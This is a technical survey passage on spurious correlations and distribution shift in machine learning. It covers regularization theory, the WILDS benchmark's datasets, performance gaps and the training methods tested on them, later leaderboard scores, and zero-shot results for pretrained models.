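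Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, give a mathematical account of ERM that at first seems to reverse the advice about regularization. They study linear regression with an L2 penalty, where the outcome depends only on core features but spurious features are correlated with the core ones. They measure the model's reliance on the spurious features by replacing an example's core features with unrelated ones and calculating the covariance between the model's prediction and the original outcome.

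With no penalty and enough data, this reliance is zero on average. A moderate penalty increases it. For example, take two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and an outcome equal to the core feature. With unlimited data, the penalized solution has these weights:

| Penalty | Weight on the core feature | Weight on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
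| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

An L2 penalty favours splitting weight between correlated features, including spurious ones, because two weights of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 1. A very strong penalty shrinks both weights almost to zero, which removes the reliance on spurious features but also makes the predictions useless. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and under certain conditions on the features, the penalty with the lowest ordinary test loss lies in the range where this reliance still increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty for average performance would therefore choose a model that uses spurious features.

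They also show that models tend to rely more on simple spurious features, meaning those whose variation is concentrated in a few directions, such as a uniformly blue background. When they made the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs less simple in this sense, their models relied less on the backgrounds.

Bombari and Mondelli study regression and don't measure worst-group accuracy, but their account is loosely consistent with the ERM results in the group DRO paper, where a strong penalty reduced worst-group accuracy on both photo datasets. The penalty helped only when combined with an objective that protected small groups.

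For overparameterized models, they analyse a regression on *p* random features, similar to the Waterbirds classifier in the 2020 paper. When *p* is much larger than the number of examples *n*, the model's predictions are nearly the same as those of a linear regression with the penalty

$$\tilde{\lambda} = \frac{2d}{\mu_1^2} \left( \frac{\tilde{\mu}^2}{n} + \frac{\lambda}{p} \right)$$

Here 2*d* is the number of inputs, λ is the penalty the developer chose, and $\mu_1$ and $\tilde{\mu}$ measure the linear and nonlinear parts of the function that produces the random features. The first term remains even when λ = 0, so an overparameterized model can rely on spurious features without any explicit penalty. But that term doesn't contain *p*, so in this setting, once a model has far more parameters than examples, adding more parameters doesn't increase its reliance on spurious features.

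The claim that larger models hurt small groups therefore holds only under some conditions. It holds best for upweighted training with weak regularization, when the model is large enough to fit all its training data, one group is rare and a spurious feature is highly informative. It doesn't hold for ERM, where worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size in the 2020 experiments and sometimes improved with size in Pham and colleagues' experiments. Subsampling reversed the effect, making larger models better for the worst group.

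Strong regularization weakens the effect but doesn't always remove it. Sagawa and colleagues found that, with a strong enough penalty, large upweighted models outperformed small ones on Waterbirds and the simulated data, but the small models still had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA.

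## The WILDS benchmark and the gaps it measured

Most of the experiments on model size used Waterbirds and CelebA, where researchers had chosen the spurious attribute in advance. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) looked for failures of this kind in data from real applications. Their benchmark, WILDS, has ten datasets, each with a fixed training, validation and test split and a fixed performance measure.

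### Natural shifts and three criteria

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. Most earlier benchmarks created one deliberately. Waterbirds changes the backgrounds of photographs, Colored MNIST changes the colors of handwritten digits, and PACS can test a model on photographs after training it only on cartoons and other stylized pictures. These datasets isolate a single change, which makes experiments easy to interpret.

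Koh and colleagues also wanted natural shifts because success on constructed shifts may not carry over to them. Earlier studies had found models that were robust to artificially corrupted images but not to a change of dataset. In one case, a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images.

They set three criteria for including a dataset:

- **A large drop in performance.** A standard model had to do much worse with the shift than without it.
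- **Relevance to a real use.** Specialists in each field helped to choose the split and the metric.
- **Potential leverage.** The training data had to come from several sources, with labels identifying the source of each example, so that a training method would have something to learn from. No model can cope with arbitrary changes.

### Distributions as mixtures of domains

WILDS calls each source of data a domain. A domain might be a hospital, a world region or a person who writes reviews, and it has its own fixed distribution of examples, $P_d$. The training and test distributions are two mixtures of these domains:

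$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

The weights $q_d$ give each domain's share of the data and add up to 1.

In a subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, but in a different proportion. For example, 5% of the training images might come from Africa, while all of the test images do. The usual goal is to minimize the error on the worst domain. In domain generalization, none of the test domains appear in training, and the usual goal is a low average error on them.

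Group DRO covers any subpopulation shift among the groups in its training data, but it gives no guarantee for a domain with no training examples. Many real problems are hybrids, in which a model must do well both on new domains and on every subpopulation within them.

Five WILDS datasets involve only domain generalization. Models have to recognize animals in photographs from new camera traps, tumors in tissue from a new hospital, genetic treatments of cells in new experimental batches, and wheat heads in new countries, and predict the properties of molecules with new structures.

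### The five datasets with subpopulations

**CivilComments** is the only pure case of subpopulation shift. The inputs are comments on online articles. At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and the label is whether most of them found it toxic. There are 269,038 comments for training and 133,782 for testing. Each of the 16 overlapping groups combines one of the two labels with a mention of one of eight identities, regardless of who wrote the comment. The metric is the lowest accuracy among these groups.

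Koh and colleagues assigned articles to the splits at random, so the training and test comments have much the same mix of groups. Only the scoring creates a shift, by treating the worst group as if it were the entire test distribution. To measure small groups more accurately, they tripled the size of the original test set and merged some identities. For example, "other religions" combines Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other beliefs. Each of the 16 groups now has at least 500 test comments, but a failure on one of the merged identities could go unnoticed.

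**FMoW**, short for Functional Map of the World, contains satellite images labelled with one of 62 types of building or land use. Training uses 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, and testing uses 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018 at other locations. Each combination of year and region is a domain. The test years are new, but the same five regions appear in training and testing. The metric is accuracy in the worst region.

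In **PovertyMap**, a model estimates how wealthy a village is from an eight-channel satellite image, which includes a channel for light at night. The label is an index of household assets from surveys of 19,669 villages in 23 African countries. Researchers train the model on 13 or 14 countries and test it on four or five others, repeating this with five different sets of test countries.

Because wealth is a number rather than a category, the PovertyMap metric is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual wealth. It is 1 for a perfect increasing linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship. The score is the lower of the correlations within urban and rural villages, because a model can do well overall just by distinguishing urban villages from rural ones. In new countries, the standard model's correlation was 0.78 overall, but only 0.59 among urban villages and 0.46 among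 rural ones. Unlike overall accuracy, overall correlation can be higher than the correlation within every group.

**Amazon** contains product reviews labeled with the reviewer's star rating, from one to five. The model trains on 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people and is tested on 75 reviews from each of 1,334 other people. The metric is the tenth percentile of accuracy across reviewers.

**Py150** tests code completion. The model takes up to 256 tokens of Python code (words, symbols or fragments of them) and predicts the next token. The training files come from 5,477 repositories (projects' code collections) and the test files from 2,471 others. The metric counts only class and method names, which programmers mostly use completion for. These make up about 12% of the test tokens. Punctuation, which is often easy to predict, makes up about a third and would have far more influence on an average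 over all tokens.

### Choosing a comparison

A worst-group accuracy of 32% is little evidence of a shift's effect unless there is a figure for the same task without the shift. Researchers often measure a model's in-distribution (ID) performance on new examples from the training distribution, then subtract its out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, measured on the shifted data.

The difference combines two effects. Write $A(P \to Q)$ for the performance of a model trained on distribution *P* and tested on *Q*, and abbreviate the training and test distributions to "tr" and "te". Then

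$$A(\text{tr} \to \text{tr}) - A(\text{tr} \to \text{te}) = \underbrace{A(\text{tr} \to \text{tr}) - A(\text{te} \to \text{te})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{A(\text{te} \to \text{te}) - A(\text{tr} \to \text{te})}_{\text{effect of the shift}}$$

The first term would remain even if developers trained a model entirely on data from the test distribution. Koh and colleagues recommend also measuring in-distribution (ID) performance on the test distribution to isolate the second term.

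In the wheat dataset, a model trained on images from Europe had an accuracy of 16.0% on one set of American images, compared with 49.6% averaged over all the test sets. When the researchers included images from the test locations in training, accuracy on the American set rose only to 34.7%. It was still far below the new average of 63.3%, partly because leaves hid some of the wheat heads. Much of the original low score was therefore due to the difficulty of the images.

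The ideal comparison would be test-to-test, where a model is both trained and tested on the test distribution. To be fair, that model would need as many training examples as the original model had, but no WILDS dataset has enough from the test distribution. For FMoW and PovertyMap, the researchers instead used a mixed-to-test comparison. They replaced some of the training examples with the same number from the test distribution, then tested on other examples from that distribution. This holds constant the difficulty of the test data, the amount of training data and the type of model.

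A mixed-to-test comparison can underestimate in-distribution performance because the model has to fit both distributions. But a high score shows that a single model can handle both, so the task is not too hard for that type of model.

Py150 uses the ordinary train-to-train comparison. It has many repositories, and most were split at random, so the new ones should be about as difficult as those in the training set.

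For CivilComments and Amazon, the ID figure is the model's average accuracy. The OOD figure is its accuracy on the worst group for CivilComments and on the tenth-percentile reviewer for Amazon. This comparison controls for less because the two figures describe different examples, which may not be equally hard. Crowdworkers may disagree more about comments that mention certain identities, and some reviews contain few clues to their rating. For example, one customer complained that the color of a pair of shoes faded quickly but gave them five stars.

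To find out how much of each gap comes from differences in difficulty, researchers would need to train a model on each group alone. But fewer than 4% of the CivilComments training examples mention Black people, and the average Amazon reviewer contributed only 196 training reviews. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these differences may explain part of both gaps.

### The gaps under standard training

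The table gives results for models trained with ERM, with standard deviations in brackets. The standard deviations are across the five sets of countries for PovertyMap and across repeated training runs for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Metric | Comparison | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2% (0.1) | 56.0% (3.6) | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 48.6% (0.9) | 32.3% (1.3) | 16.3 |
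| PovertyMap | Lower of urban and rural correlation | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 (0.06) | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.15 |
| Amazon | Tenth-percentile accuracy | Average | 71.9% (0.1) | 53.8% (0.8) | 18.1 |
| Py150 | Accuracy on class and method names | Train-to-train | 75.4% (0.4) | 67.9% (0.1) | 7.5 |

The gaps can't be used to rank the datasets by severity, because they come from different comparisons. For FMoW, Koh and colleagues report enough figures to calculate the gap in three ways. Worst-region accuracy on the later images was 32.3%, which is 26.0 points below worst-region accuracy on images from the training period, 20.7 points below average accuracy on the later images, and 16.3 points below the mixed-to-test figure. With the comparison used for CivilComments, FMoW's gap would be 20.7 points instead of 16.3, or about a quarter larger.

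The researchers used a separate validation set to choose training settings and decide when to stop training. For the four hybrid datasets, this set had a shift similar to the test set's but came from different years, countries, reviewers or repositories. Using validation data without the shift made little difference. In the experiment that compared the two on FMoW, worst-region accuracy was 31.9% with unshifted validation data and 32.8% with shifted data. Idrissi and colleagues found a much larger drop in worst-group accuracy when they selected models by average accuracy, but the WILDS researchers used the same worst-group metrics on both validation sets.

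The WILDS baseline models are small by current standards. The baselines for CivilComments and Amazon were DistilBERT models, a compact version of BERT, and those for the satellite datasets were moderate-sized image networks. The absolute accuracies date from 2020 and 2021, and a newer model might have smaller gaps.

### Toxic comments by identity

CivilComments has the widest gap and repeats the pattern from the first section. The ERM model was 57.4% accurate on toxic comments that mention other religions. The test set has 520 of these comments, 0.4% of the total. The model missed about 220 of them, roughly 2% of all its mistakes. The table's figure of 56.0% is lower because it averages each run's worst group, which can differ from run to run.

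It was less accurate on toxic comments in general because they are a minority of the data. Koh and colleagues therefore also trained models that give the toxic and non-toxic labels more equal influence. Their full breakdown by identity comes from one of these, a group DRO model with those two labels as its only groups. For each identity, the table adds the share of test comments mentioning it that are toxic, calculated from the group sizes.

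| Identity mentioned | Test comments | Share toxic | Accuracy on non-toxic comments | Accuracy on toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 13,361 | 9% | 92.6% | 69.2% |
| Female | 16,449 | 14% | 90.0% | 73.7% |
| Other religions | 3,500 | 15% | 87.4% | 72.0% |
| Male | 14,295 | 15% | 88.4% | 75.1% |
| Muslim | 6,982 | 23% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| LGBTQ | 4,426 | 27% | 76.0% | 73.7% |
| White | 7,969 | 28% | 73.4% | 78.8% |
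| Black | 4,872 | 32% | 72.2% | 79.6% |

Accuracy on non-toxic comments falls almost steadily as the toxic share rises. The model wrongly flagged 27.8% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people, nearly four times the rate for comments that mention Christians. Accuracy on toxic comments tends to rise with the toxic share, and is lowest for comments that mention Christians and highest for those that mention Black people.

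A model that treated the mention of an identity as evidence of toxicity would produce this pattern. The training data have similar proportions, so the association helps it on average. But the pattern could also arise if non-toxic comments about race were more heated, or if crowdworkers found them harder to judge. The figures for "White" and "Black" are nearly the same, which suggests that the topic of race matters more than which race a comment mentions, although some comments mention both.

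Which group the model serves worse also depends on the metric. The model wrongly flags a larger share of non-toxic comments when they mention Black people than when they mention Christians. But a flag is slightly more likely to be wrong on a comment mentioning Christians: about 51% of the flagged comments in that group were non-toxic, compared with about 43% for comments mentioning Black people. This is because so few comments mentioning Christians are toxic.

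### Chance and the spread across reviewers

On the Amazon dataset, accuracy for individual reviewers ranged from 12% to 100%. Some spread is inevitable because each reviewer has only 75 test reviews. If every reviewer had a true accuracy of 71.9%, the standard error would be 5.2 points, and Koh and colleagues calculate that the tenth percentile would be 65.4%. The observed tenth percentile was 53.8%, so chance alone can't explain the spread.

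Chance would produce a gap of 6.5 points by itself, but it doesn't follow that it accounts for 6.5 of the observed 18.1. Independent sources of spread add up as variances, not as distances from the average. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, a tenth percentile 18.1 points below the average implies a standard deviation of 14.1 points. Subtracting the variance due to chance leaves a standard deviation of 13.2 for the reviewers' true accuracies:

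$$\sqrt{14.1^2 - 5.0^2} \approx 13.2$$

(The chance component is 5.0 here, not 5.2, because true accuracies now vary and those far from 50% have smaller standard errors.) The tenth percentile of true accuracy would then be about 55%, only one percentage point above the observed figure. The differences between reviewers are real, but the calculation doesn't show whether the model serves some people badly or their reviews are harder to interpret.

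Little of the gap comes from the reviewers being new to the model. On new reviews by people whose earlier reviews were in the training data, average accuracy was 74.7% and tenth-percentile accuracy was 57.3%, a gap of 17.4 points.

### When two shifts coincide

The other hybrid datasets behave differently. The next table compares results on familiar data (new examples from the years, countries, reviewers or repositories used in training) with results on the official test set. Depending on the dataset, the group result is for the worst region, the lower of the urban and rural correlations, the tenth-percentile reviewer, or class and method names.

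| Dataset | Familiar data, overall | Familiar data, group | New data, overall | New data, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 59.7% | 58.3% | 53.0% | 32.3% |
| PovertyMap | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | 74.7% | 57.3% | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Py150 | 74.5% | 75.4% | 69.6% | 67.9% |

In FMoW, the regional gap was large only when the test images came from later years than the training images. Accuracy in the worst region was 1.4 points below the average on images from the training period and 20.7 points below it on images from 2016 onward.

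Africa was the region that fell behind. Its accuracy was 69.1% on images from the training period, the second highest of the five regions and well above the average, but only 32.3% on the later images. The other four regions lost between 3 and 11 points. An auditor who tested the model by region on images from the training period would not have detected the problem in Africa.

Average accuracy fell to 53.0% on the later images, below the worst-region accuracy of 58.3% on familiar data. This was possible because the images within the regions had changed.

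Koh and colleagues considered several causes for the model's lower accuracy on later African images. Africa had few training images, but Oceania also had very few and kept the highest accuracy of any region. A new satellite sensor came into use in 2014, but they found a gradual decline in accuracy, with no sharp change at that point. Africa's mix of land uses differs from the rest of the world's, with many more single homes and far fewer recreational facilities. This difference may contribute, but the model did well on earlier African images, so it can't be the whole explanation unless the mix changed over time.

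Including some later images in training raised worst-region accuracy from 32.3% to 48.6%, so the model could learn the new patterns at least in part. Koh and colleagues write that this version of the model had no large regional disparity. That seems to understate the gap, because its average accuracy on the later images was 57.4%, 8.8 points above its worst-region accuracy.

On PovertyMap, moving to new countries lowered the overall correlation by 0.04 and the lower of the urban and rural correlations by 0.12. Models did worse on rural villages on average, which the researchers suggest may be because nighttime light there is uniformly low or absent. Still, removing the nighttime channel reduced the rural correlation in new countries by 0.06, more than the overall drop of 0.04, so the channel seems to carry useful information even in rural areas.

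Py150 shows a small effect of the same kind. Class and method names were slightly easier to predict than the average token in familiar repositories but slightly harder in new ones, since every project has its own names but uses the same punctuation and keywords.

### Datasets without large drops

WILDS can't show how common such gaps are, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with a large drop in performance. They acknowledge this and describe several datasets they left out.

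One was a collection of driving photographs, in which a model had to identify which of nine kinds of object were present. Accuracy was 87.1% on a mix of day and night images and 89.7% on images taken outside daytime. A model trained on New York images scored 87.9% in New York and 86.9% in California. Other researchers had found larger drops on the same photographs when a model also had to locate the objects, so the result may depend on the task as much as on the shift.

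Training on older reviews also reduced accuracy only slightly. On Amazon reviews written after the training period, a model did at most 1.1 points worse in any year than one trained on reviews from the later period. On Yelp reviews, the largest drop was about three points. A model trained on reviews of books, films, electronics and home goods was 7.8 points less accurate on clothing reviews than one trained on clothing reviews, but for most other product categories the difference was small or absent.

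Chance exaggerated the differences in accuracy between Yelp reviewers. Average accuracy was 71.5% and the tenth percentile was 56.0%, a gap of 15.5 points, nearly as wide as Amazon's. But each reviewer had only 25 test reviews, and chance alone would have put the tenth percentile at 60.1%. The variance calculation used for Amazon gives a true tenth percentile of about 61%. This is a rough estimate because, with 25 reviews, a reviewer's accuracy can change only in steps of four points.

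Two other datasets had large gaps but were unsuitable for a benchmark of distribution shift. In police stop-and-frisk records, accuracy differed widely by race, but training only on the group with the lowest accuracy didn't help. In a genomics dataset, models had trouble fitting several cell types at once even without a shift.

Selecting datasets for large drops could also exaggerate the drops, just as the lowest of many group accuracies tends to be too low. This bias is probably small for the five datasets with subpopulations, because their gaps are several times the variation between runs or were measured across many reviewers or repositories. PovertyMap's gap is the least certain, at 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.06 across sets of countries.

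The excluded datasets can't be used to estimate how often such gaps occur either. They were candidates because somebody already suspected a shift and the data were public. Medical records and school exams, where a gap could do serious harm, are mostly too private to become benchmarks.

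## What narrowed the gaps on WILDS

Koh and colleagues also tested whether three training methods designed for distribution shifts (group DRO, CORAL and IRM) would do better than ERM on the WILDS datasets. CORAL and IRM add a penalty to the ERM loss to make the model treat all training domains alike.

CORAL (correlation alignment) penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's last-layer features. IRM (invariant risk minimization) penalizes features for which the best linear classifier differs from one domain to another. Suppose 95% of waterbirds in one photo collection have water behind them, but only 60% in another. The best classifier for the first collection would rely more on the water, so IRM discourages the model from using it. Bill shape is equally informative in both collections, so IRM doesn't penalize it.

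The table gives results on the five datasets with subpopulations, using each dataset's official metric, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | CORAL | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 56.0% (3.6) | 70.0% (2.0) | 65.6% (1.3) | 66.3% (2.1) |
| FMoW | 32.3% (1.3) | 30.8% (0.8) | 31.7% (1.2) | 30.0% (1.4) |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 (0.06) | 0.39 (0.06) | 0.44 (0.06) | 0.43 (0.07) |
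| Amazon | 53.8% (0.8) | 53.3% (0.0) | 52.9% (0.8) | 52.4% (0.8) |
| Py150 | 67.9% (0.1) | 65.9% (0.1) | 65.9% (0.1) | 64.3% (0.2) |

All three methods beat ERM on CivilComments, where group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points, less than half of the 36-point gap between ERM's worst-group and average accuracy. None of them beat ERM on the other four datasets that involve subpopulation shift. On the five datasets that involve only domain generalization, the only improvement was on camera-trap photographs, where CORAL raised the score, which counts every species equally, from 31.0 to 32.8.

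### Where the gain on CivilComments came from

CivilComments is the only one of the five datasets whose test groups all appear in training. ERM did worst there on toxic comments, which are a minority of the data, so Koh and colleagues tried several ways of giving them more influence.

| Training method | Groups used in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 92.2% | 56.0% (3.6) |
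| Upweighting | Toxic or not | 89.8% | 69.2% (0.9) |
| Group DRO | Toxic or not | 90.2% | 69.1% (1.8) |
| Upweighting | Toxic or not × mentions Black people or not | 89.2% | 66.2% (1.2) |
| CORAL | Same four groups | 88.7% | 65.6% (1.3) |
| IRM | Same four groups | 88.8% | 66.3% (2.1) |
| Group DRO | Same four groups | 89.9% | 70.0% (2.0) |

The CORAL and IRM models were trained like the upweighted model, on comments drawn equally often from each of the four groups, but with a penalty added. They did no better than upweighting alone with the same groups. The researchers also tuned the size of each penalty and selected the smallest value they tried, so the gains over ERM came from the sampling.

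Drawing toxic and non-toxic comments equally often raised worst-group accuracy by 13.2 points without using identity labels in training. Group DRO's best result was only 0.8 points higher, which is less than the standard error of the difference. Both methods lowered average accuracy by similar amounts. Group DRO raised the average error rate from 7.8% to 10.1%, or about 3,100 more mistakes on the 133,782 test comments.

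Koh and colleagues added the second attribute because, after they balanced the labels, non-toxic comments mentioning Black people had the lowest accuracy of any non-toxic group. With equal sampling from the four groups, half of the sampled comments mention Black people, compared with fewer than 4% in the training data. Accuracy on those comments improved slightly, but it fell for some other groups, such as non-toxic comments mentioning LGBTQ people. Upweighting gave lower worst-group accuracy with these four groups than with the two labels alone.

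Group DRO avoided that loss, perhaps because it can reduce a group's weight once the model fits that group well. Its lead over upweighting with the same four groups was 3.8 points on the test set but only 1.1 on the validation set, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The researchers also tried 512 groups, one for every combination of the label and the eight identities, and got a result similar to those of the other group DRO models. With about 269,000 training comments, the average group would have about 500 examples, but most groups that combine several identities must have far fewer.

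Having human moderators review the comments a model is least sure about isn't a dependable alternative, because letting a model abstain when it is unsure can make its accuracy on minority groups even worse (Jones et al., cited in Koh et al.).

### Why no method beat ERM on the other datasets

Koh and colleagues attribute the other failures to domain generalization. The test data come from new years, countries, reviewers or repositories, and group DRO gives no guarantee for domains absent from training.

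That can't be the whole explanation, because group DRO also did no better than ERM on new examples from the domains used in training. Its worst-region accuracy on FMoW was 57.8%, compared with 58.3% for ERM. On PovertyMap, the lower of the urban and rural correlations was 0.54 for group DRO and 0.57 for ERM. On Amazon, tenth-percentile accuracy was 55.8% for group DRO and 57.3% for ERM.

Part of the reason may be that the training groups differed from the groups the benchmark scored. In FMoW, the training domains were years, so group DRO optimized for the hardest year, while the benchmark scored the hardest region. In PovertyMap, the training domains were countries, while the benchmark scored urban and rural villages separately.

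Using regions as groups on FMoW probably wouldn't have helped much. ERM was more accurate than average on African images from the training period, so group DRO would likely have given them little extra weight. Accuracy on African images fell only in the later period, and the training data contained no sign of the drop.

The difficulty on Amazon is different, because some reviewers give ratings that are hard to predict from their text. A method that focuses on the highest loss can concentrate on these reviewers, for the same reason that a group with random labels can dominate group DRO. Koh and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they ruled out a simpler one, that the model needed more training on rare star ratings. When they balanced the five ratings, tenth-percentile accuracy fell to 52.0%.

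### Unlabelled data

Labels are often much scarcer than raw data. Satellites photograph the whole world continuously, but people have to identify the buildings in the images. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) introduced WILDS 2.0, which added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets. The update left out Py150, because the label for code is the next token, which is always in the file already. It also left out a dataset of cell images, because unlabelled examples are rarely available for that task. The labelled data and the metrics stayed the same.

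They tested three kinds of method:

- **Domain-invariant methods** make the features of labelled and unlabelled data look alike. CORAL matches their means and covariances, while DANN trains a second classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart and penalizes features that let it succeed.
- **Self-training** uses the model's own predictions as labels for the new data. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update these labels continuously. Noisy Student first trains a "teacher" model until it stops improving, then trains a "student" on the teacher's labels.
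- **Self-supervised pretraining** sets the model an artificial task on the unlabelled data before ordinary training begins. SwAV learns to put altered versions of the same image into the same cluster, and masked language modelling hides words for the model to fill in.

Where they could, the researchers used unlabelled data from the test domains, such as satellite images from the test years. CivilComments had no such data, so they used 1.55 million additional comments without identity annotations from the original dataset. They also trained ERM models with the true labels of the "unlabelled" examples, where these were known, to see how much the missing labels mattered. Dashes mark combinations they didn't run.

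| Training method | FMoW | PovertyMap | CivilComments | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.8% (1.5) | 0.49 (0.06) | 66.6% (1.6) | 54.2% (0.8) |
| CORAL | 34.1% (0.6) | 0.36 (0.08) | – | 53.3% (0.0) |
| DANN | 34.6% (1.7) | 0.33 (0.10) | – | 53.3% (0.0) |
| Pseudo-Label | 33.7% (0.2) | – | 66.9% (2.6) | 52.3% (1.1) |
| FixMatch | 32.1% (2.0) | 0.30 (0.11) | – | – |
| Noisy Student | 37.8% (0.6) | 0.42 (0.11) | – | – |
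| SwAV | 36.3% (1.0) | 0.45 (0.05) | – | – |
| Masked language modelling | – | – | 65.7% (2.3) | 53.9% (0.7) |
| ERM with the true labels | 58.7% (1.4) | – | 69.4% (0.6) | 56.4% (0.8) |

FMoW is the only one of the four datasets where unlabelled data clearly helped. Noisy Student gained 3 points over ERM, and SwAV gained 1.5. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that FixMatch did worse than Noisy Student because constantly changing the predicted labels harms generalization. Faulty code probably doesn't explain the poor results, since every method except CORAL beat ERM on a standard test of transfer from photographs to sketches.

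The successful methods also depend on data augmentation, which means altering an image in ways that shouldn't change its label, such as cropping it or changing its colors. Comments and reviews can't be altered as reliably, so the researchers didn't use augmentation on text. Augmentation made no difference to ERM on PovertyMap.

The results of training with true labels suggest that the gaps have different causes. On FMoW, the labels raised worst-region accuracy by 24 points, eight times Noisy Student's gain. The main problem there was the lack of labelled training images from the later years. On CivilComments, adding almost six times as many labelled comments as the original training set contained raised worst-group accuracy by less than 3 points, to about the level that group DRO had reached without them.

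The Amazon result is the most discouraging. Adding about 200 reviews from each person in the test set, with their true ratings, left tenth-percentile accuracy 17 points below the average, compared with 18 for ERM on the original data. A single model that isn't given the reviewer's identity can't learn that one customer gives five stars to shoes that fade and another gives three. The result supports the suspicion that much of the gap exists because some people's ratings are hard to infer from their text. If so, a better training objective can do little to close it.

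### Scores since 2021

WILDS has a public leaderboard with fixed data and metrics, but many later scores come from papers that set their own rules. A score is comparable with the original results only if it uses the same test data, groups and metric. An improvement can be credited to the training method only if the pretrained model and labelled data are also the same.

On FMoW, the ERM baseline alone varies by almost 4 points. ERM scored 32.3% in the original paper and 34.8% in WILDS 2.0, where image augmentation accounts for about a point of the increase. Wizwand's *Infrastructure classification on FMOW WILDS (test)*, a web table that collects scores from papers, has two ERM entries from 2021, at 31.7% and 30.9%, both using DenseNet-121, the network from the original benchmark. With the same network, Fish, which favours training steps that reduce the loss in several domains at once, scored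 34.3%. That is higher than both ERM entries in the table but lower than the augmented ERM model in WILDS 2.0.

A later list, Wizwand's *Satellite Image Classification on FMoW WILDS*, gives these worst-region accuracies in entries dated December 2024:

| Method | Worst-region accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep feature reweighting (DFR) | 42.8% |
| LISA | 35.5% |
| Fish | 34.6% |
| IRM | 32.8% |
| CORAL | 32.8% |
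| ERM | 31.3% |
| Group DRO | 31.1% |

Here IRM is 1.5 points ahead of ERM, but in the original comparison it was 2.3 points behind. Differences of this size depend on tuning and chance. LISA, which trains on blends of examples from different domains or with different labels, is less than a point above the best ERM baseline.

Only DFR stands out. It keeps the trained network's features and retrains the last layer, usually on held-out data. FMoW's shifted validation images date from 2013 to 2016, closer to the test years than anything in the training set. If DFR's last layer was trained on them, some of its gain may come from newer labeled data rather than the method. This effect could be large. In the mixed-to-test experiment, ordinary ERM reached 48.6% when later images replaced half of its training data.

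For Amazon, the highest tenth-percentile accuracy in Wizwand's *Sentiment Analysis on AMAZON-WILDS (test)* is 56.0%, which both Fish and plain ERM reached. Both used BERT, while the original baseline of 53.8% used the smaller DistilBERT, so the whole improvement came from the better pretrained model. Average accuracy also rose, to 73.5%, so the gap between average and tenth-percentile accuracy narrowed by only about half a point.

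CivilComments scores are the hardest to compare. Wizwand's *Toxicity Detection on CivilComments (test)* lists a method called LEIA at 71.6% worst-group accuracy in February 2026, 8.4 points above ERM in the same table. But that ERM entry has a worst-group accuracy of 63.2% and an average of 85.4%, compared with 56.0% and 92.2% in the original benchmark, so the two baselines must have been trained or scored differently. LEIA is 1.6 points above the original group DRO model. Wizwand also lists several other versions of the CivilComments task, with top worst-group accuracies of 72.6%, 78.8% and 81%.

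The choice of groups can produce differences this large by itself. The group DRO model from the previous section had its lowest average accuracy among the 16 groups, 69.2%, on toxic comments mentioning Christians. If an evaluator merged all eight identities into one, the model's accuracy on toxic comments mentioning any of them would be about 75%, counting a comment once for each identity it mentions. Worst-group accuracy would rise by almost 6 points without any change to the model, unless the model did worse on toxic comments that mention no identity.

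Finer groups can have the opposite effect. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) divides CivilComments by the original identity annotations and reports that one fixed model was 44.0% accurate on non-toxic comments mentioning Black people. The model wrongly flagged 56% of them, compared with 28% for the group DRO model in 2021. This group can still be badly served, but the models and the groupings both differ, so the comparison doesn't show that toxicity classifiers have become worse.

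### What broad pretraining changes

A model can also start from much broader data than any one benchmark provides. CLIP, the image-and-caption model mentioned earlier, can classify photographs without task-specific training by comparing each image with a short description of each label and picking the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot use.

A model used zero-shot is not trained on the benchmark's skewed training set, which removes one source of spurious correlation. But photographs on the web have their own correlations, and most waterbirds in them are probably near water too. In Wizwand's *Image Classification on Waterbirds 95% (test)*, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is 43.5% on the worst group and 73.2% across groups. Tuning on the task raised these to 56.9% and 80.6%. This narrowed the gap from 30 points to 24, although 95% of the birds in the training set are on their usual background.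 The tuned model still did slightly worse on the worst group than the ERM-trained ResNet-50 in the group DRO paper, which scored 60.0%.

Tuning could widen or narrow the gap. It rewards the model for using the background, but it also teaches the model to tell the birds apart, which helps every group. The Waterbirds label mentions logistic regression, which suggests that the researchers trained only a linear classifier on CLIP's features. Tuning every layer or using another dataset, such as CelebA, could have a different effect.

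A similar comparison exists for text in Wizwand's *Group Robustness on Amazon-WILDS (test)*, which has 2022 results for GPT-Neo, an open language model with 1.3 billion parameters. An adapter is a small network trained on the output of a larger model that stays fixed. The contrastive version also learns similar representations for examples that share a label but that the larger model represents differently.

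| Use of GPT-Neo | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 86.7% | 79.4% | 7.3 |
| Adapter trained with ERM | 93.6% | 87.2% | 6.4 |
| Contrastive adapter | 92.6% | 87.9% | 4.7 |

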